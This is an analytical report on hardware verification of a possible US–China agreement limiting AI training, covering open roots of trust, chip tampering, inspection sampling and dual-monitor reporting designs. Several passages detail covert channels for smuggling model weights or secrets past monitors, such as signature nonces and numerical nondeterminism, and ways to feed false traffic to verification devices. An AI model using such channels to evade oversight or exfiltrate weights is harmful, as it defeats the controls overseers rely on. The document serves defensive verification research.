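In October 2023 several senior members of Congress from both parties called for limits on American cooperation with China on RISC-V. Michael McCaul, who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused China of using RISC-V to escape American control of the technology needed to design chips. One proposal was to require American companies and individuals to get an export licence before working with Chinese organisations on RISC-V. The following month, 18 lawmakers asked the Commerce Department what it planned to do.

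Their concern has some basis. American export controls work best where China depends on a supplier that Washington can regulate, and a good open core removes one such dependence. American engineers who fix faults in a shared design also help the Chinese companies that use it.

The Swiss organization that oversees RISC-V replied that its members share a published standard, much like internet standards, and that restrictions would cut companies off from markets and talent. American export rules generally do not cover published information, and China already has copies of the specification and many of the designs. A restriction could therefore limit only future cooperation. American companies might also lose influence over a standard that their Chinese competitors would keep developing.

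In 2024 the Commerce Department told lawmakers that it was reviewing the risks and had to avoid harming American companies in international RISC-V groups. The critics are probably right that RISC-V helps China, but a ban on cooperation would leave most of that help in place. The main reason for rivals to use an open root of trust is that experts from both countries can examine it, and a ban would make that harder.

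### Public designs can still contain flaws

Anyone can search an open design for hidden functions, but they won't necessarily find them. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, name OpenTitan and Caliptra as possible starting points for AI chips that several countries could trust. They warn that someone could introduce a subtle weakness during design that reviewers would miss later, so they propose that the designers justify every choice to partners who do not trust them. They expect a chip's logic to be easier to check after the fact than its physical defences, which are harder to analyse mathematically.

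Reviewers can miss accidental faults even when a design is open. In 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich reported 37 new bugs in open RISC-V processors, which they found by running automatically generated programs on simulated versions. The open code made the bugs easier to find, but they had gone unreported while the code was public.

The same year, researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, found a more serious flaw in a Chinese chip by running identical instructions on RISC-V processors from different makers and comparing the results. The C910, a core from Alibaba's chip company T-Head, mishandled certain vector instructions, which process several numbers at once. The faulty instructions wrote directly to physical memory and bypassed the checks that keep programs apart, so any ordinary program could take over the whole computer.

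The researchers called the flaw GhostWrite. Because it was in the silicon, T-Head could not fix it with an update, and owners had to turn off the vector instructions, about half of the instruction set. At least one European cloud company was renting out servers with the chip. T-Head had published code for the C910 in 2021, but it is unclear whether the public version included the faulty circuits. There is no sign that anyone planted the flaw, but a planted one could look the same. A foreign customer would have as much reason to ask about it as China had to ask about Intel's empty-password fault.

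### From published code to a chip in the hand

Suppose reviewers from two rival states have read every line of an open design and found nothing wrong. The design must still go through several steps before it becomes a working chip, and someone could tamper with it at each one:

1. A program translates the code into a network of logic gates. A corrupted program could add gates, but reviewers can use a second program from another supplier to check that the network does what the code specifies.
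2. Engineers add the closed memory and analogue blocks and arrange everything in a layout. Reviewers of the public code have never seen these blocks.
3. The foundry makes masks from the layout and manufactures the chip. It could change the masks or the chemical treatment of the silicon.
4. A factory tests the chip, installs its secrets and certifies its identity. It could keep copies.
5. Other companies package and transport the chip, and any of them could substitute another one.
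6. Someone loads the firmware. This is the easiest step to verify, because reviewers can build the firmware from the public code and compare hashes.

Researchers have shown that the third step is a realistic concern. In 2016 a University of Michigan team added a tiny analogue circuit to an open-source processor and had the chip manufactured on a 65-nanometre process. The circuit collected a little charge each time a program performed an unusual operation, and after enough repetitions it gave the program full privileges. Ordinary tests would be very unlikely to repeat the operation often enough to trigger the circuit.

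An attacker can also sabotage a chip without adding a circuit, by changing its dopants, the small amounts of other elements that manufacturers add to silicon to control how each transistor behaves. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed on paper that changing the dopants in a few transistors could weaken a random number generator based on Intel's. The output would still pass standard tests of randomness, but an attacker who knew about the change would have far fewer possibilities to try. The wiring would look the same under a microscope.

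### Comparing silicon with its design files

The most direct check is to photograph a finished chip and compare it with the layout. In 2023 Endres Puschner and colleagues in Bochum, Germany, published a test of this method on four chips made on 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometre processes. To simulate tampering by a foundry, one team secretly altered the design files in 40 places so that they no longer matched the finished chips. A second team opened the chips, took thousands of images with an electron microscope and used software to compare each logic cell with the one in the files.

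| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Changes made | 40 |
| Changes found | 37 |
| Changes missed | 3, all on the 28-nanometre chip |
| Logic cells examined | More than 1.5 million |
| False alarms | About 500 |

The software raised a false alarm for only about one cell in 3,000, but false alarms still outnumbered real changes by more than 13 to 1, so a person would have to look at each suspicious cell. Checking a few hundred cells is manageable for one chip. The researchers attributed the missed changes largely to image quality and expected better equipment to help.

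This is encouraging for a security chip but less so for an AI processor, because the method missed changes even at 28 nanometres and advanced AI chips use processes of around 5 nanometres or less. A separate chip such as OpenTitan could use an older process that laboratories can image reliably, but Caliptra has to use the same process as the large chip around it.

Someone with physical access can put a device on the wires between a separate root-of-trust chip and the processor. CHIPS Alliance gives this as a reason to put the root of trust inside the processor. But its threat model excludes attackers who open the chip's package, which a state could do with hardware in its own data centre. Designers therefore have to choose between a separate root of trust that inspectors can image and an integrated one that is harder to bypass.

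The comparison also requires the complete layout, which OpenTitan's public files do not include. An independent laboratory could buy a Chromebook and photograph its security chip, but it could not compare the images exactly without Nuvoton's layout and the foundry's cell library. Caliptra's finished circuits also cannot match its public code exactly, because each class of chip has a key built into its circuits to protect the factory secret.

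This kind of imaging destroys the chip, but infrared light passes through silicon, so a camera can photograph a chip from behind without damaging it. The American engineer Andrew Huang has demonstrated this with fairly cheap equipment. The light's wavelength is too long to show individual transistors on a chip made with a modern process, but the method could reveal a substituted chip or a large block of circuitry that should not be there.

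### Which questions of control an open design settles

An open design gives a state most of the control over which algorithms a chip uses, because the state can see them and, if it pays for a new version, replace them before manufacture. It also mostly resolves the problem of foreign ownership of the design. A Chinese company can keep using OpenTitan's code even if lowRISC or the American government objects, though it might lose help with later faults. The memory and analogue parts still belong to somebody else unless China designs its own.

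Who controls the firmware depends on how the manufacturer sets up the chip. Caliptra can require signatures from both the vendor and the owner, while in OpenTitan only the silicon creator can sign the earliest updatable stage. A state can be the silicon creator only if it has its own chips made instead of buying finished ones.

No one can tell from a published design who has copies of the factory secrets or whether the foundry followed the layout. China could solve both problems for itself by using a Chinese factory and a Chinese certificate authority. Foreign inspectors could then read the design but would have no particular reason to trust the chip, so they would have to take part in manufacturing or sample the finished chips.

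## Designing a verification device that China and its rivals could both accept

If China and the United States agreed to limit the training of large AI models and let each other check their data centres, verification devices in each country's data centres would report to the other government on what the AI chips there were doing. Publishing the device's design would help, but neither government could be certain that the factory had followed it.

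Each government would need accurate reports from the devices in the other's data centres, and assurance that the devices in its own neither leak secrets nor disrupt the computers. Any rule that gives China more control over the devices on its soil would also give the United States more control over the devices in American data centres that report to Beijing.

### The authentication problem in nuclear inspections

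Arms control specialists have worked on a similar problem since the 1990s. An inspector can check whether a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead by measuring the radiation that comes out of it, but the full measurement would reveal secrets of the warhead's design. The usual solution is an information barrier, a device that analyses the radiation internally and shows only a green or red light. The warhead's owner worries that the device might store or transmit the full measurement. The inspector worries that it might show green whatever the container holds, which specialists call the authentication problem.

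The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on information barriers together from 1996 to 2002, but never used them to inspect warheads under a treaty. Britain and Norway later jointly developed an information barrier from fairly simple electronics.

In warhead inspections, the two sides can authenticate a measuring device by building several identical copies. The inspectors choose one at random to measure the warhead and another to take home and dismantle. The copy that measured the warhead usually has to stay behind, because it may still hold secrets. The same would apply to a device that had handled an unreleased AI model, so American inspectors would probably have to open it in China.

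Taking a device apart reveals more when its parts are simple. In 2019 the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described an information barrier built with the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II. The chip has only a few thousand transistors, and nobody making one decades ago had a reason to tamper with it to cheat a warhead inspection.

Glaser and two colleagues had proposed in 2014 to avoid electronics in the measurement itself. Suppose a genuine warhead would add mᵢ counts to the detector in position i. The owner secretly loads that detector with N − mᵢ counts beforehand, so after the measurement it shows:

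(N − mᵢ) + mᵢ = N

If the warhead is genuine, every detector shows about the same number and the inspector learns nothing about mᵢ. A fake produces different numbers. The inspector randomly chooses which set of loaded detectors to use on the warhead being checked and which to use on one that both sides accept as genuine, so the owner cannot prepare a set to suit a fake. The detectors can be tubes of gel, with no chip inside, in which neutrons leave visible bubbles.

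In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, Cankaya concludes from this work that after three decades, researchers had failed to build electronics that both sides could trust, apart from extremely simple custom chips. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

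Data centres are harder to check than warheads in one respect. A warhead inspection needs one yes-or-no answer about an object that stays the same, while a data centre may run millions of jobs a day over links that carry 100 gigabits per second, far too much for a device without a processor to analyse. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds similarities between nuclear material and advanced AI chips, since both are expensive and countable and come from a concentrated supply chain. It also notes that the nuclear agency works only with the consent of the states it inspects.

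### How far researchers trust AI chips

Most researchers who study AI agreements doubt that rival states could soon rely on AI chips to report their own activity, though this would be the simplest plan because many chips already contain a root of trust. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six separate ways to check compliance: security features inside the chips, network taps, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They expect the chip features to reveal the most about what a chip is doing, but list untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems.

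Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, are sceptical about adding new functions to AI chips. Nvidia and Huawei might both have to take part, and new chips would need several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's AI computing. No one could verify the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, conclude that no single technique protects chip production well enough and recommend several layers of defence.

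*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, warns that the security of existing chips would probably not withstand an attack by a state. The treaty would therefore use location data from chip firmware only as supplementary evidence. Cankaya goes further and advises researchers to give very low priority to processors that two rival states could both trust.

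Harack and colleagues think confidential computing, which lets a chip process data that the chip's owner cannot read, could cover an important part of AI computing fairly quickly because leading chips already have it. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. But confidential computing on an Nvidia chip depends on Nvidia's keys, and after the H20 dispute China is unlikely to accept those as the only evidence. The United States would have the same objection to Huawei's keys.

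The doubts are weaker for a small, separate device, because a factory can make it on an older process that is easier to inspect. Harack and colleagues estimate that a focused effort could design, build and install such devices in as little as several months. But Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around both on-chip and separate devices until there is much more research.

Most of these proposals come from researchers at American and British institutions. Some Chinese scientists are also interested in verification. Harack and colleagues cite a 2024 meeting in Venice where Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue Lan joined Western colleagues in a dialogue that stressed the need for it, but this is not a Chinese government position on who should make the hardware. Beijing's rules for computers used in China are still the best guide to what it would want, though its regulators wrote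 them for domestic buyers and might make exceptions for a treaty.

### Four ways to divide control

The designs differ mainly in whether the two states share control of a part, each keep their own, or leave it with the owner of the data centre. For a data centre in China, the division would look like this:

| Design | Keys | Firmware | Manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint open chip | Each state certifies its own key in every chip | Both states sign each version | A factory that both states watch |
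| Two monitors | Each state controls its own monitor's key | Each state signs its own | Each state makes its own |
| Chinese-built device | China issues them | China writes it and Americans inspect it | China |
| Recomputing samples | Each state controls the keys of its own computers | Each state uses its own | Each state supplies its own checking computers |

One option is for engineers from both countries to design a chip together, publish the design and have it made under joint supervision. To protect production, Aarne and Petrie suggest that an international body could lock the factory's machines so that they make only the agreed design. Inspectors from each side would watch the production line, and someone other than the manufacturer would test every chip. Chips would go to randomly chosen test laboratories, and each data centre would receive a random mix, so a saboteur could not steer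 a bad batch to a particular customer.

This would give China its own algorithms, a full view of the design and a veto over firmware. It would satisfy a demand for Chinese manufacturing only if the factory was in China, and the United States would then need even stronger supervision. Washington would also have to let American engineers develop a security chip with Chinese colleagues, although some members of Congress have opposed much looser cooperation on RISC-V.

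The main danger is a weakness that both teams miss, because every device in both countries would contain it. Whichever government found it first could use it against the other.

Aarne and Petrie describe sending everything through two monitoring chips with the same specification, one from each bloc. If their outputs differ, the device locks. Other countries could trust the result too, as long as the two blocs did not conspire. However, both sides would still have to trust the enclosure and the component inside it that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one side's enclosure inside the other's.

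*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device that avoids the shared comparison chip. It sits on the links between a data centre and the outside world. An American processor computes hashes of the traffic and sends them to Washington over optical fibre. A passive splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, gives China an identical copy of the signal. China recomputes the hashes from its own copy of the traffic, so it would notice if the processor sent anything else.

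The American processor might still hide a message in the exact timing or wavelength of the light. Chinese equipment therefore converts the signal to electricity and back to light, then sends it on at fixed times. Another splitter lets the American processor confirm that the hashes went through unaltered. Engineers from both countries can examine a glass splitter under a microscope far more easily than a processor.

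The data centre's own traffic could also carry hidden messages, because network packets contain fields that need unpredictable values. To fill these, each government's equipment commits to a random number before seeing the other's. The device then combines the two numbers bit by bit:

z = a ⊕ b

The symbol ⊕ means that each bit of z is 1 if the corresponding bits of a and b differ. If at least one government chose its number at random, z is random and neither government can steer it.

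Of the four designs, this one best fits China's wish for domestic control of the parts it relies on. China's monitor could use Chinese algorithms, keys, firmware and chips, and might borrow from the TPCM. But an American processor would read unencrypted traffic inside a Chinese data centre, and the CAC would probably find this hard to accept even if China monitored the only route by which data could leave. The United States would have to accept that a disagreement between the monitors blocks the report. A cheating host could exploit this by causing "faults" whenever it had something to hide.

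Cankaya notes that a malicious monitor can also reveal one bit to its own government by deliberately producing a wrong result at a chosen moment. The two states would need a limit on faults and an agreed procedure for investigating them. Without that procedure, a broken cable or a real violation could lead to a dispute that nobody can settle.

The design also needs testing in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues simulated it in software at about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, over 2,500 times as much. Other engineers have built equipment that cleans traffic at that speed, but they have not built this complete system.

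A Chinese-built device that Americans inspect would be the easiest design for Beijing to accept, because China would choose the algorithms, issue the keys, sign the firmware, own the design and run the factory. American inspectors could read the source code, pick devices at random and compare them with the design files.

If China made the device's root of trust, the United States would have to rely on hardware from the government it was checking. China could forge reports with copies of the signing keys, or replace devices after the inspectors had left. Cankaya would treat any processor as untrusted, even after inspection, unless the state relying on it had made it domestically.

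A Chinese-built device could still be useful for measuring things that Americans can check independently. If a Chinese meter measured the data centre's electricity use, for example, inspectors could bring their own meter and compare the readings. A Chinese-built device would be a poor choice as the only source of evidence about which programs were running.

The last approach repeats part of the data centre's work. While the data centre runs, a device records hashes of its traffic. Later, the United States picks some of the hashes at random, and China has to bring the matching data and programs into a room guarded by both countries. Computers from each country check that the data fits the hashes, then repeat the computation. If their results agree, only the verdict leaves the room.

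Each government trusts its own computers, so nobody has to agree on a trusted chip. The number of checks needed does not depend on how much work the data centre does. With 3,200 random checks, the United States would have a 96 percent chance of catching China if only one record in a thousand were false.

The room's location matters a great deal to China. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that the parties build and guard together. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call the mutually trusted computing infrastructure needed for such reruns "a tall order". Cankaya would put the room inside the data centre under inspection, so confidential data never leaves the site. Beijing would probably prefer this, but Washington would have to station guards and bring computers there.

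Repeated AI computations do not always give exactly the same answer, because the order in which chips add numbers can change the rounding. A checker that tolerates small differences also leaves room for hidden messages. Cankaya and colleagues estimate this at about 0.1 bits per token, a token being the short piece of text that a language model produces at each step. For 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens per second each:

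200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

At that rate, someone could smuggle out a one-terabyte AI model in less than three days in the worst case, where every chip is busy and the cheater controls every output. Software that always gives the same result would close most of the gap. Cankaya and colleagues point to code that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in April 2026, which suggests that repeatable results are practical in a large commercial model.

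Even perfect recomputation checks only the traffic that goes through the device. A hidden radio or a second cable could bypass it, and the data centre could do secret work as long as the results did not leave. Verification would therefore depend as much on guards and searches as on cryptography.

If neither state trusted any of these designs, they could use blunter methods. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of about 128 chips with fast connections inside each group but very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still answer users' questions, but would be inefficient for a large training run spread over many groups. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes two options with greater drawbacks: showing the other state every workload in full, or switching the chips off while its inspectors watch. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) also treats a complete shutdown as the last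 resort. Switching the chips off avoids most arguments about roots of trust, but the owner loses the income and research they would have produced.

### One report, signed twice

Suppose the two governments choose the two-monitor design for a data centre in China. Each device contains a Chinese chip with an SM2 key and an American chip with an ECDSA key on the P-384 curve. Both chips read the same traffic, x, and produce one report per minute:

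1. Beijing and Washington each send the device a new random number, N_C and N_U.
2. Each chip computes both SM3(x) and SHA-384(x), and checks that the other chip has the same results.
3. The chips put together a report, M, with the device's number, the minute, the two random numbers and the two hashes.
4. The Chinese chip signs M with SM2, and the American chip signs it with ECDSA.
5. Washington checks both signatures, confirms that the certificates tie both keys to the same device, and looks for its own random number and any missing minutes.
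6. If everything matches, Washington accepts the report and stores it.

At this point, Washington has accepted only that some traffic with these hashes passed through the device. To learn whether the work was allowed, it has to select that minute for recomputation. China must then produce data that matches both hashes. To substitute harmless data, it would need to find data with the same hashes as the original under both SM3 and SHA-384.

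Each chip computes both hashes. If the Chinese chip computed only SM3 and the American chip only SHA-384, they could sign hashes of different data, and nobody would notice until Washington selected that minute.

Requiring both signatures means neither government has to rely on the other's algorithm, and it adds little data. The hashes and signatures take up 32 + 48 + 64 + 96 = 240 bytes, or about 346 kilobytes per device per day.

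However, a chip could hide a message in the random number k behind each signature. It could replace k with up to 48 bytes of stolen data, and the signature would still be valid. If Washington secretly kept a copy of the American chip's private key, it could calculate k from the signature and read the data. One report would be enough to leak an encryption key, but leaking a one-terabyte model at 1,440 reports a day would take about 40,000 years.

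China can prevent this by contributing to k. The American chip chooses k₀ and reveals R₀ = k₀G, where G is the curve's fixed point. China then sends the chip a random number t, which it keeps secret from Washington, and the chip must sign with k = k₀ + t. Checking an ECDSA signature already involves calculating kG, so China can confirm that:

kG = R₀ + tG

The chip must commit to k₀ before it receives t, so it cannot set k to carry a message. China never learns k₀, so it cannot work out the private key. The United States would want the same protection from Chinese chips in American data centres.

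### When both chips read the same false data

Two signatures do not help if both chips receive false data. China could place a computer between the AI servers and the device and have it send traffic from a permitted job, while the real traffic left through another cable. Both chips would hash the false traffic correctly and produce valid signatures, so Washington would accept the report. A TPCM has a similar weakness when it relies on an agent inside the computer it is checking.

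Let q be the chance that someone feeds false data to the device without detection. Let p be the chance that someone has corrupted a particular chip, and assume that these events are independent. The chance of a false report is then:

One chip: q + (1 − q)p

Two chips: q + (1 − q)p²

If p and q are both 1 percent, the second chip lowers the risk from 1.99 percent to 1.01 percent. A third chip or a stronger algorithm would barely lower it further, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from q. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why money spent on seals, cable inspections and guards may reduce the risk more than another signature would.

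Giving each chip its own splitter at a different point on the cable would help, since a cheater would have to deceive both. Measuring power use would help more. If the declared jobs should use 30 megawatts and the power meters show 50, inspectors know that something is missing even if every hash matches. Baker and colleagues include such sensors among their six methods, although the comparison depends on good estimates of how much power each job needs.

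Recomputation catches false data only if the data does not match a real computation. A careful cheater could run the permitted job on a few chips and send that job's real traffic to the device, while the other chips trained a prohibited model. Inspectors would therefore also have to account for every chip's time.

### Opening 60 devices out of 1,000

The United States could open some of the devices to look for tampering. If K of N devices have been altered and inspectors open n at random, the chance that at least one altered device is among them is:

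P = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n devices from N. For 60 devices out of 1,000, and assuming that inspectors always recognise tampering when they see it:

| Altered devices | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 10 | 46% |
| 20 | 71% |
| 50 | 96% |

Whether 60 is enough depends on how many devices a cheater has to alter. According to Aarne and Petrie, secretly training a large model would require altering many devices, but getting a finished model out might take only one. Random inspection is therefore a good defence against a secret training run but a weak one against theft of a model. Inspectors would have to open 950 devices to have a 95 percent chance of finding a single altered one.

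Repeating the inspection improves the odds of finding an altered device. If inspectors opened a new random sample of 60 devices every month and the same device stayed altered all year, they would have about a 52 percent chance of finding it. But China might restore the device before an inspection, so the visits would need to come at short notice.

Even detailed imaging of chips can miss small changes, so it is optimistic to assume that inspectors would always recognise tampering. If they recognised only half of the altered devices they opened, the chance of finding at least one out of 50 would fall from 96 to about 79 percent, and the chance of finding a single altered device would fall to 3 percent.

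A low chance of discovery may still deter a state that badly wants to avoid exposure. In the model Cankaya uses, cheating is not worthwhile if the chance of getting caught, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain. The loss would have to be about 17 times the gain if the chance were 6 percent, but only slightly larger than the gain if it were 96 percent.

These percentages apply only to devices in data centres that the United States knows about. A commenter on *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the online version of Cankaya's paper, objected that the two states would at least need a chip-tracking method that both trusted. Cankaya agreed, but left the problem out of the design and thought the solutions were more political than technical.

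Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI had located the facilities holding only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it had concentrated on large sites. Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A state could train a prohibited model across several of these smaller centres without tampering with any declared device.
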